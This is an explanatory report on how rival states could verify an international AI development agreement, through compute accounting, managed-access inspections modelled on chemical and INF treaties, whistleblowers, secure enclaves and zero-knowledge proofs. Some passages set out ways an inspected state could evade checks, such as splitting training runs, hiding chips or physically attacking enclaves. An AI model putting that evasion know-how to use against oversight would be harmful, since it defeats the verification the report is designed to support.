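A cryptographic proof could confirm a claim while revealing almost nothing else. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. The record of which model ran is enough to check the claim about B's tested model. A record of the model's actions could show what B's users were doing, so the rule should require one only if it restricts what the model may do.

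### Proving that something did not happen

B can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can prove that it has none, because A can always suspect that B hasn't shown everything. *Verification for International AI Governance* offers a partial solution. Computing power is finite, so the more of it B accounts for, the less B can have used for anything else.

If B accounts for 95 per cent of its site's computing capacity, the other 5 per cent would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, but less than six days to reach 10²⁴. A can therefore accept a rough account under the high limit but needs a nearly complete one under the low limit. The account must also cover lawful work, so a ban on one activity can expose all the others. Inspectors would confirm the account by compute accounting and by recomputing a sample of the work.

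The calculation also assumes that A knows how many chips B has. A secret chip factory would invalidate it, though according to the same report, money and skilled workers used in known factories are not available for secret ones.

B could avoid accounting for its work if the rule limited the number of chips instead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as separate violations. A rule against unauthorised data centres needs much less information, because inspectors could just count the chips. But the states would have to cap a site at about 8,000 chips to make it need a full year, instead of 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. They would be giving up 92 per cent of their computing to avoid showing how they use it. Few governments would accept that, except perhaps in an emergency.

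### What each kind of data gives away

The following table compares the data that inspectors might ask for.

| Data | What it helps to prove | What it reveals | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The most work a site could have done | The scale of B's computing | Military and commercial |
| Location of chips | That declared chips are where B says they are | Possible targets for attack or spying | Mainly military |
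| Power use | Roughly how much computing took place | When the site is busy, and perhaps with what kind of job | Commercial, and military if the site does defence work |
| Network traffic, volume only | Whether chips are working together as in training | The timing and size of jobs | Commercial, sometimes military |
| Network traffic, full copy | Which work the chips actually did | Potentially weights, training data and requests | All three |
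| Hashes | That a file is the one B declared or tested | Very little, apart from when the file changes | Slightly commercial |
| Training code | How B trained a model | B's training methods | Commercial |
| Weights | Which model B has and how it behaves | The whole model | Commercial, and military for a defence model |
| Users' requests | That chips were answering users, and for what purposes | Private conversations and customers' business | Personal and commercial |

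The entries describe each item on its own. As the previous section explained, a rival can combine harmless-looking data and infer much more.

A hash can reveal a short message, though nobody can work backwards from a hash to a terabyte of weights. An inspector who suspects that a user typed a certain sentence can hash that sentence and see whether the result matches. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing it prevents this, provided that B keeps the number secret.

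How much a power meter reveals depends on where inspectors put it. Wasil and colleagues think a site's total energy use would give a rough estimate of the operations it performed, good enough to catch only large violations. Baker and colleagues say a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre, while precise measurement of each chip might require changes to the servers. Inspectors who use the site total have to subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment, which increases their error. An error of 5 per cent in the final estimate could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Meters on single chips would catch more cheating but also reveal more to A about each job.

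### Declaring chips and declaring their use

A list of the chips B owns is less sensitive than a full record of what B did with them. The record contains the weights and training methods, which are valuable to anyone who obtains them. A competitor gains little from knowing that B has 100,000 chips at a certain address. Baker and colleagues therefore consider declarations of ownership easier to obtain than records of use.

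Armed forces may disagree, because an adversary could use a map of their chips to choose targets. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, the addresses could help someone plan a cyberattack even in peacetime. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

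Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite a similar danger. They add that states can shield their sites and deter attacks on them. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because an attack on a nuclear base risked nuclear war. B might doubt that its threats would deter A from attacking an ordinary commercial building, especially through sabotage that A could deny.

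The dispute matters less for a site of 100,000 chips, since satellites will probably find it anyway. It matters more for small military sites, where B could also most easily hide chips from A. As a compromise, B could give A a list of hashes, each made from one site's address and a random number. A would choose a few entries, B would reveal those addresses, and inspectors would visit. This would let A test the list without ever learning all the addresses. A would still need other ways to look for sites that B left off the list.

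### Leaving small users alone

A threshold reduces disclosure by exempting everyone below it. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which exempts universities, small companies and people with a powerful computer at home. A high threshold also makes inspection easier, because small violations are hard to distinguish from measurement error. Baker and colleagues suggest the threshold could be even higher, perhaps at hundreds of thousands of chips, since the largest projects were already near that scale in early 2025.

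The threshold for the projects inspectors look for has to be below the rule's limit. On the assumptions used for B's site, 2,000 chips running for 90 days perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors who look only for projects at least that large can enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but could miss a run that breaks a limit of 10²⁴.

A limit on training operations can also miss the danger it is meant to prevent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, uses such limits only as a stand-in. Ideally, Scher and Thiergart would require developers to get international approval of a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They consider AI safety too poorly understood to discuss such a rule in detail. An advantage of the limits is that inspectors can count operations without deciding what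 is dangerous.

Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need a quarter of that in two years. Spending more computing on each answer can also improve a model's performance, and a limit on training doesn't count that computing. The parties would have to lower the limit from time to time, and each reduction would require a more complete account of B's work. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given ability forever, and see verification as a way to gain time for defences. A few copies of a very capable model may also be dangerous, even though running them takes too few chips to cross the threshold.

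B could also split a forbidden run into many small jobs. *Verification for International AI Governance* says inspectors can counter this by checking small jobs at random. If B divides a run into 1,000 pieces and inspectors examine one job in 100, they will almost certainly pick at least one piece. But if they recognise a piece only one time in ten, their chance of catching B falls to 63 per cent. At the same recognition rate, examining one job in 1,000 lowers it to about 10 per cent. The rule should count linked jobs as one training run, because otherwise B could claim that each piece was legal.

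### What cloud providers already know

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run data centres for others. A provider has to track how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators use these records, much as they use banks' records to detect money laundering. They argue that billing information and basic technical data would probably let a provider estimate the amount of computing and tell large-scale training from inference. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test.

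*Verification for International AI Governance*, however, cites the same paper and says that reliably classifying computing jobs is very difficult even when customers aren't hiding anything. Cloud records are thus a more dependable guide to how much computing a customer used than to what kind of job it was, so a rule that relies on them should be based mainly on the amount used.

The United States began to give providers such a role in 2023 under Executive Order 14110, which called for them to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues also wanted to cover domestic customers. They wanted to include companies that run their own data centres too, because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by using its own, although such a company would be reporting on itself.

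State A also can't simply believe the records of state B's providers, because they answer to B's government. A can still use the records as a cross-check, because B would have to make false bills agree with the meters, the declarations and the chip count. Within one country, a regulator can rely more on providers, although some have invested in the developers they would be reporting on.

### A rule for A and B

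With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the checkable form of the agreement between A and B might be:

*In every period of 30 days, each state shall account for at least 98 per cent of the chip-hours at its declared site as idle time, as the running of models whose hashes are on the agreed list, or as training declared in advance.*

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so B's site has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. The sentence allows B to leave 1.44 million of them unexplained, enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. B would need four years of these gaps to reach the limit, so the wording can allow for broken chips and poor records without leaving room for a large secret run. If the limit were 10²⁴, B could reach it with the unexplained hours from a single month. B would then have to account for 99.92 per cent of its chip-hours to keep a full year's gaps below the limit, compared with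 92 per cent under the higher limit.

A needs to know the number of chips, the hashes of the models, the times when chips were idle and the amount of declared training. It also needs some way to test B's statements about these, but under this rule its inspectors have no reason to read training code or users' requests. B must declare training before it begins, which tells A something about B's plans. The states could limit what A learns by requiring B to declare only the size and dates of a run.

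B's site may also run non-AI scientific calculations, which would count as unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors or agreeing on a separate way to verify it. Military work is harder to fit in. B could put the hash of a secret defence model on the list, but A would then be approving a model it had never tested. If the states instead exempted 5,000 chips for military use, those chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months, and A would have to decide whether it would accept that.

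The sentence covers only the declared site. A would need a separate promise that B has no other large collection of AI chips, and would have to rely on intelligence, records of chip sales and perhaps visits to suspicious buildings to check it.

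## How to let human inspectors in without showing them everything

State A has to know how many chips B has before it can check how B uses them. If B declares 100,000 but has 120,000, it can account for every declared chip-hour and still run 20,000 chips in secret. A can send inspectors to count the chips, but they will also see, overhear and remember other things while they are there. Arms inspectors therefore often work under managed access, in which the inspected party may cover or withhold things if it answers the inspectors' question in another way.

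### What a host may cover and what it owes in return

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens military depots and ordinary chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its fullest rules on managed access are in Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. They apply to challenge inspections, which a member can request at short notice when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so inspectors have practised these rules in exercises but not with a host accused of cheating.

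The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It can let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of showing them all, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. Because a full analysis of a sample might reveal a company's recipe, the host may also insist that the test show only whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their residues, are present.

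In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may cover things to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. A nervous host and a suspicious inspector will disagree about what counts as reasonable.

Before going in, the inspectors must write a plan listing the areas they want to see and give it to the host, which can suggest changes at any stage. They must start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable and go further only if they have to. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the team.

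### What inspectors may do with what they have seen

Covers don't hide everything, so the treaty also restricts what inspectors do with the information they collect. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what their task requires. They may not record information they come across by accident if it has no bearing on compliance. Photographs and plans that they need for only one site can stay locked up there. The organisation must give a state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state.

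The OPCW's detailed policy (2017) sorts confidential information into classes by how much damage a leak would do. The last column of this table lists what might belong in each class at a data centre.

| Class | Damage from a leak | Examples from chemical inspections | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state or company | General reports on inspection results | Overall results of a year's visits |
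| Protected | Substantial | Unpublished details of production, plans for inspections | Chip counts for each hall, dates of coming visits |
| Highly protected | Serious | Photographs, site plans, lists of customers | Photographs, floor plans, network layout |

If a host reveals something sensitive without choosing a class for it, inspectors have to treat it as highly protected. The class determines only how carefully people handle the information, and members' declarations go to every other member government whatever their class. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, dozens of governments would receive B's chip count but not the inspectors' photographs.

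Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave. The head of the organisation can punish those who break them and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity so that a court can try them. However, the organisation accepts no liability for leaks by its staff. If an inspector stole a model's weights, the owner would bear the loss, which is a good reason to keep inspectors away from weights.

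### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) kept inspectors outside the missile factories. Harahan (2019) describes how this worked in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, mostly from the American side, because he was the historian of the American agency that carried out the inspections.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railway wagons. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart inside a closed canister by that 20-centimetre difference. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant and watch its gates day and night for as long as 13 years, but they could never go in.

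The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, sets out how they sorted the traffic:

1. Every shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile had to leave through one gate, and the host had to declare it beforehand. The plant could have two other exits at most, with sensors on them.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile, they let it go without looking inside.
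3. If the vehicle was large enough but the host said it held no missile of that size, inspectors could look for large containers inside. The host then had to show that none of these held a banned missile.
4. If the host declared a missile, inspectors measured its canister from the outside and used a scanner to find the length and diameter of what was inside.
5. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look in, but the missile stayed where it was.

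The inspectors chose which canisters to open. If the plant had shipped 80 canisters a year, to take an illustrative figure, the openings alone would have had a 10 per cent chance of revealing a single hidden SS-20 and a 67 per cent chance of revealing at least one of ten. The openings backed up the scanner, which let inspectors leave most canisters closed. Harahan credits Soviet negotiators with proposing the scanner, while Coe and Vaynman credit the Americans with the idea of a sensor at the factory.

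The United States had no plant making a missile that resembled a banned one, but the Soviet Union expected the same inspection rights. It stationed inspectors at the gate of the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until 1987. The plant still made other motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The inspectors could examine only vehicles carrying something larger than the Pershing's first stage.

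Both sides also had to prevent the inspectors' equipment from collecting more than the treaty allowed. The host examined each item on arrival and could lock it away until the team went home. During ordinary visits to other sites, only the host's escorts could use the inspectors' cameras. Each picture came out as two instant prints, one for the inspectors and one for the host.

The INF inspectors were citizens of the rival state, and the protocol allowed them to disclose what they learned with their own government's permission. The Soviet Union therefore had to assume that the US government would hear of anything an American inspector saw, so it could protect its secrets only by keeping them out of the inspectors' sight. An international inspectorate can protect secrets further by telling one state whether another passed without sharing everything the inspectors know, but the state receiving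 the result then has to trust the inspectorate.

Monitoring a gate works for large objects that can't leave any other way. AI chips partly fit this description. A server with eight of them weighs more than 100 kilograms, so moving 2,000 chips would require removing 250 servers. Once inspectors have counted B's chips, watching the loading docks can help them keep the count up to date. But someone could carry out a copy of the weights on a portable drive or send it through a cable, and a guard at the gate wouldn't notice.

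### Turning a secret measurement into a yes or no

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect than missiles because the measurement that would identify a warhead is secret. The radiation from a warhead shows what kind of plutonium it contains, and a full recording could help someone work out the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement inside a closed case, compares it with a threshold both sides agreed on, and shows only a green or red light.

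In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would let the agency confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without learning how the weapons were made. A device would show a green light only if the container held plutonium, the plutonium had the mix of isotopes typical of weapons, and there was more than an agreed amount of it. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put the arrangement into effect.

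Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing a barrier together in 2007. In an exercise two years later they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of the warhead, so no real secret was at risk.

In both projects, the partners had to decide whose device to trust. If the inspecting party builds it, the host may suspect a hidden memory or transmitter that stores or sends the full measurement. If the host builds it, the inspectors may suspect a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container. Designing it jointly doesn't fully solve this, because whoever was last alone with the device could have altered it. Inspectors can't take it apart afterwards to check, because the host won't release a machine that has measured a warhead.

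One remedy is to build several copies of the measuring device and choose among them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten. The inspectors pick one for the measurement and take four others home to dismantle. If the host has altered all ten, the inspectors will find out. The host's best strategy is to alter two, which gives it only a one-in-nine chance that the inspectors use an altered device and take home four unaltered ones. This assumes that the inspectors can recognise an alteration, which is easier with simple electronics. The host also needs to examine some copies, in case the design itself could leak secrets.

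At B's data centre, the device that compares the hash of the loaded weights with the approved hash would also be an information barrier. Its electronics would be more complicated than a radiation counter's, so both sides would have to check more of it for hidden functions. Physicists have also proposed a zero-knowledge warhead test, which never records the secret.

### A visit to state B's data centre

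A procedure for B's site can combine the chemical and missile rules. If each server holds eight chips and each rack holds four servers, the site has 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks.

1. **Agree the route.** B provides a map drawn to scale and marks the areas it considers sensitive. The inspectors write their plan from the map. B knows they are coming but not which racks they will choose.
2. **Examine the equipment.** B's escorts check everything the inspectors bring, and phones stay outside. Inspectors use tape measures, seals, paper forms and a camera that only the escorts operate.
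3. **Watch the doors.** From the time they arrive, inspectors record every vehicle that leaves and look inside any that could hold a server.
4. **Cover what the count doesn't need.** B turns off screens, removes papers and hangs sheets over the network cabling, because its layout could show a competitor how B links chips for training.
5. **Count the racks.** Inspectors walk every aisle and compare what they find with the map. They look from the doorway into any other room large enough to hold racks.
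6. **Open a random sample.** In each rack they choose, inspectors compare the serial numbers with B's declaration and check the seals from the last visit, or attach new ones. B's staff run a short agreed calculation on the servers, because anyone can stick a genuine label on a dummy.
7. **Check what goes out.** B reads the inspectors' notes and keeps a duplicate of each photograph. If B thinks a note goes beyond the plan, the two sides seal it and leave it at the site until they settle the matter. Both sign the report.

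The sample can be small. If 2 per cent of the racks don't match the declaration, inspectors who open 150 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. An ordinary INF visit allowed ten inspectors and lasted up to 24 hours. Working in pairs, with each pair taking 15 minutes per rack, they could open 150 racks in seven and a half hours.

Repairs will complicate inspections because chips fail regularly at a site this large, and B's engineers have to break seals to replace them. B could record each repair and keep the broken seals and failed chips in a locked store for the next visit. If 50 chips are missing from the store, inspectors can ask B to account for them.

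B will need fewer covers if it has already moved its military computing to a separate site. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among its best practices.

### What the inspectors still won't know

After such a visit, A knows with some confidence how many chips B has at the site and which ones. A can work out the most computing those chips could do, but not what they actually did.

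Under the chemical treaty, inspectors on a challenge visit may have to wait up to 108 hours after entering the country before they get inside the site. They can wipe a surface and find traces of a substance that the host has removed, but a chip keeps no comparable trace once its owner has cleared its memory and loaded another program. In a wait that long, the host couldn't easily remove thousands of chips with inspectors at the exits for part of the time, but it could replace the software on all of them.

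Leaving the screens uncovered would not help much either, because B controls what they display. Wasil and colleagues think that data-centre inspections could detect unauthorised training only if the chips also keep some kind of activity log. For the A and B rule, then, A can use a visit to establish the total number of chip-hours but needs another method to find out how B used them.

### Asking the people who work there

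B's engineers know what the chips did. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and interviews also have precedents and require little preparation. Neither method needs access to the weights or any new equipment at the site.

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving whistleblowers secure and anonymous ways to report, legal support, and rewards for information that proves correct. Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In 2016, information from three people about the misuse of customers' money at the investment firm Merrill Lynch led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards.

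However, those whistleblowers reported to an authority in a country whose law protected them. An engineer in B who passes information to A would probably be committing a crime under B's secrecy laws. B would have to change its law to let staff report a few specified matters, such as undeclared training runs, to a named inspectorate. Baker and colleagues also have in mind narrow reports that are not made public. The narrow scope would also protect B, because staff could report an illegal run without explaining how B trains its models.

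B could still stop its employees from making contact, for example by monitoring their phones. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular in-person interviews. Inspectors could draw names at random from the staff list and spend the same time with each person, so B couldn't tell from the length of a meeting who had talked. The questions would be part of the agreed plan. An engineer might have to say whether she had worked on any run missing from the declaration, but could refuse to describe the methods used. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such detectors.

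The main weakness is that a small, loyal team can keep silent. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent with 100 people, 40 per cent with ten and 23 per cent with five. If B picks ten people loyal enough that each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the overall chance falls to about 5 per cent, below the 20 per cent A needed to deter B in the earlier invented example. These calculations also assume that people decide independently, which is probably untrue of colleagues who have promised each other silence or who all fear prison.

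Nobody outside B can measure that loyalty, so A can't reliably estimate its chance of hearing about a breach. A designer should treat interviews and whistleblowers as an extra risk for a cheater, and use the information from them to choose which racks or buildings to visit.

### How to tell that managed access is failing

A single refusal means little, since the host may have good reason to fear spies, as Iraq did. But if B closes the same hall on every visit and rejects each alternative the inspectors suggest, A learns nothing more about it from further visits. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself.

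For such a clause to be fair, the states have to agree in advance how much B may withhold. They might let B cover 50 racks per visit and require it to uncover the same racks next time. Fifty racks hold 1,600 chips, which would take about five years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations. They would reach a limit of 10²⁴ in only 18 days, so B would have to cover far fewer racks or inspectors would have to visit much more often.

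The position of a cover also matters. If A is checking how many chips B has, B can cover the cabling without affecting the check, but covering the serial numbers would prevent it. If the rule instead banned B from training models on its chips, the cabling would be evidence, because it shows whether the chips are linked closely enough for a large training run. Before inspectors accept a cover, they should be able to name the other evidence that will answer their question. If they can't, their report should say that the visit failed on that point.

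Inspectors can also cause the failure by collecting more than their task requires. They may ask about customers when the plan concerns chips, request photographs of equipment unrelated to the count, or bring an instrument with undeclared functions. B should log each request against the plan so that it can show a pattern if it complains. Under the INF protocol, the host could have an inspector who broke the rules removed from the list and sent home. An inspector who memorises what he sees leaves no such evidence, so B should decide what to cover assuming that A's intelligence service will question the whole team when it returns.

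## How to test a secret model on protected hardware or by mathematical proof

A computer program is better suited than a human inspector to examining something as sensitive as a model's weights, because it can delete everything except the answer, whereas people remember what they see. State B may run only models on the agreed list, and a model must pass tests to be listed. A's experts would need B's weights to run the tests. If B ran them instead, A would have to hand over its questions and trust the score B reported.

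There are two ways around this. With confidential computing, both sides put their secrets into a machine that neither can look into. With a zero-knowledge proof, B runs the model on its own computers and then proves mathematically that the result is correct.

### Inside the protected machine

The owner of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory, and can run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. Chip makers designed confidential computing to prevent both. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that the maker burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing statements. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone tell a genuine chip's signature from a fake. When a protected session starts, the chip creates a temporary key, encrypts its working memory with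 it, and destroys the key at the end. The protected part of the machine is called an enclave.

A test of B's model would go like this:

1. Both sides read the test program, including the part that decides what may leave the enclave. Each can give the other a mock version of its files, such as invented questions or meaningless weights, to write code against.
2. One side supplies the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
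3. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip returns a signed attestation containing that number and hashes of all the software it has loaded. The random number shows that the attestation isn't an old one.
4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the program it read. It can work these out by building the program from its published source code.
5. B encrypts its weights, and A its questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them. They then send them in.
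6. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

For A and B, the program should also hash the weights it tested and release the hash with the result, so that the entry on the approved list can be linked to the test.

Reading the program can give away secrets. B's code for running the model shows how B built it, and A's code for scoring the answers shows what A is looking for. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These would be basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave, so A could approve code it had only partly read.

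### Why secrecy must run both ways

A's questions need as much protection as B's weights, since some would be dangerous to reveal and B could train its model on any it saw. This can happen by accident, because developers collect text from many places. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and others, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined. A company can promise in a contract not to keep an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator cannot check whether it has kept them.

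The results that leave the enclave can also leak information about the model. A pass or fail verdict carries one bit. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits, so even a thousand verdicts would reveal almost nothing about it. A percentage score with two decimal places carries about 13 bits. The model's full answers carry far more, although anyone who uses B's public service can also collect answers.

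But even a single bit can be a serious leak, depending on the question it answers. Suppose A adds a question about a naval sonar system to its test, to find out whether B trained the model on secret recordings. B can't see the questions, so it can't object. A gets its answer if the enclave reports a score for each question, but one planted question will rarely change the result if the enclave reports only whether the model passed a test of 500 questions. The parties should therefore fix the size of the test, the pass mark and the number of times A may run it, and perhaps let someone they both trust review the questions.

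### The trial of 2024

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for sharing data privately, tried the method in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. The institute and Anthropic each set up a server for their own files, and a third machine, in Microsoft's cloud, held the enclave. That machine used an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first AI chip to support confidential computing. OpenMined's program PySyft handled the proposals and approvals.

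The test used stand-ins instead of real secrets. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released years earlier, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology data set called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential tests. Both sides read and signed the code without opening each other's files. Only the researcher who had proposed the test received the result, but that researcher could also see the model's whole architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which a company would normally want to hide.

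Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reading and approving.

The team put off hiding the architecture and using more than one enclave, and it did not know whether the timing of messages among many chips would reveal secrets. Participants also found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. Harack has since written that the approach could be applied at scale today, but the trial does not support that claim, because its report lists scale as something still to be explored.

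### The first test with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced a more serious attempt on 27 August 2026. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret, running on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit institute for evaluating AI, tested the model with unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the attempt went further than the 2024 trial because both sides were protecting real confidential material.

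In the AVERI test, the enclave released the model's encrypted answers, not just a verdict. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them by hand, and Google did not see them.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. The technical report by Trask and colleagues qualifies this claim. Google's software for running Gemini contains private components, and the team judged it too much work to replace them all with open ones, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only harmless functions. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to compare hashes, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

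AVERI knew about these gaps and accepted them. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation, so AVERI still relied partly on Google's good faith. That may be reasonable between a company and an evaluator who already work together. State A could not accept this arrangement from state B. It would insist on verifying the attestation itself and on reading or restricting every line of code.

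Other governments' evaluators are interested in private testing. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on it by OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government.

### Who could cheat

According to Trask and colleagues, the company that runs the machine would have to collude with the chip's maker to defeat the protection. A customer who thinks this unlikely can rely on the enclave. The maker holds the keys used to authenticate each chip and writes some of the chip's innermost software, which outsiders cannot rebuild. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured because this software is the same on every chip, so nobody can use it to single out one customer.

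When the two parties are rival states, it is much easier to imagine a chipmaker colluding with one of them. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so if B is China, it has to trust that the US government has not obtained their keys or asked them to build in a hidden weakness. If B uses Chinese chips instead, A has to trust a signature from a company under B's control. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security problems with relying on chips' built-in features. They also say that checking whether a finished chip matches its published design is an unsolved problem.

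Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken such protections. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the Italian technology firm noze, notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection. A cloud company that attacked its own customers' enclaves would risk its business, but an inspected state may care more about winning the race than about any customer. The state also owns the building and can keep a chip in a laboratory for months.

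Harack concludes that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that one cannot assume it will protect state secrets. Industry built it for commercial use, without expecting the United States or China to attack it. He thinks it might be foolish to assume that either country would fail to break it.

Ansari (2026) sets a lower standard in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that inspection hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is roughly what nuclear inspectors expect from their seals. This addresses one of the two worries, because if B interferes with a chip to fake a test result and A can see that it did, A knows not to trust the result. But if A's agents extract the weights of a defence model from an enclave, B gains little from discovering it afterwards. So Ansari's standard may suit A, which wants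 a true answer, better than B, which wants to keep a secret. Keeping the machine in a jointly guarded room would help both, since neither could work on it alone.

### How much slower protected chips run

Protection hardly slows the arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured large multiplications on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. The delay comes from moving data, because the machine must encrypt whatever passes between the main processor and the AI chip. In their tests, this traffic fell to about a fifth of its normal speed. Software that sends many small messages slows down most, and the B300 lost 13 to 27 per cent of its output when serving language models. In one case, changing a single setting recovered more than half of the loss.

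*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on one server of eight B200 chips with protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its performance, while standard software without adjustments lost 30 to 40 per cent. Training on all eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent, because chips that train together constantly exchange data, and protection requires encrypting the links between them. Both teams work for firms in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. Still, the two teams agree on the cause, and software settings could explain the differences between their results.

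Earlier results for training were far worse. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues found that with four protected chips, each training step took 8.7 times as long on average as without protection, and 42 times as long for a version of GPT-2. Sending the data in larger batches cut the GPT-2 figure to about three times. The newer figure of 10 to 13 per cent applies to a single server. A large training run also sends data between thousands of servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much protection slows that down.

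A test of one model ties up one server for a few hours, so B would hardly notice even a 40 per cent slowdown. The slowdown matters if B's whole site has to run in protected mode so that every chip can attest at any time to the model it is serving. A 3 per cent slowdown would then cost B the output of 3,000 of its 100,000 chips. B would probably refuse if the slowdown were 30 per cent, which would cost it the output of 30,000 chips.

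### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on a chip maker. It has three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the inspector accepts it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, a cheat has only a tiny chance of convincing the inspector.
- **Zero knowledge:** the inspector learns that the claim is true and nothing else.

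Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston explained the idea with marbles in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Suppose B has two closed cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove to A that they hold the same number without revealing it. B secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, enough to bring each total to 100. A then decides which cup goes into which bucket. B pours the marbles in, and A counts 100 in each bucket.

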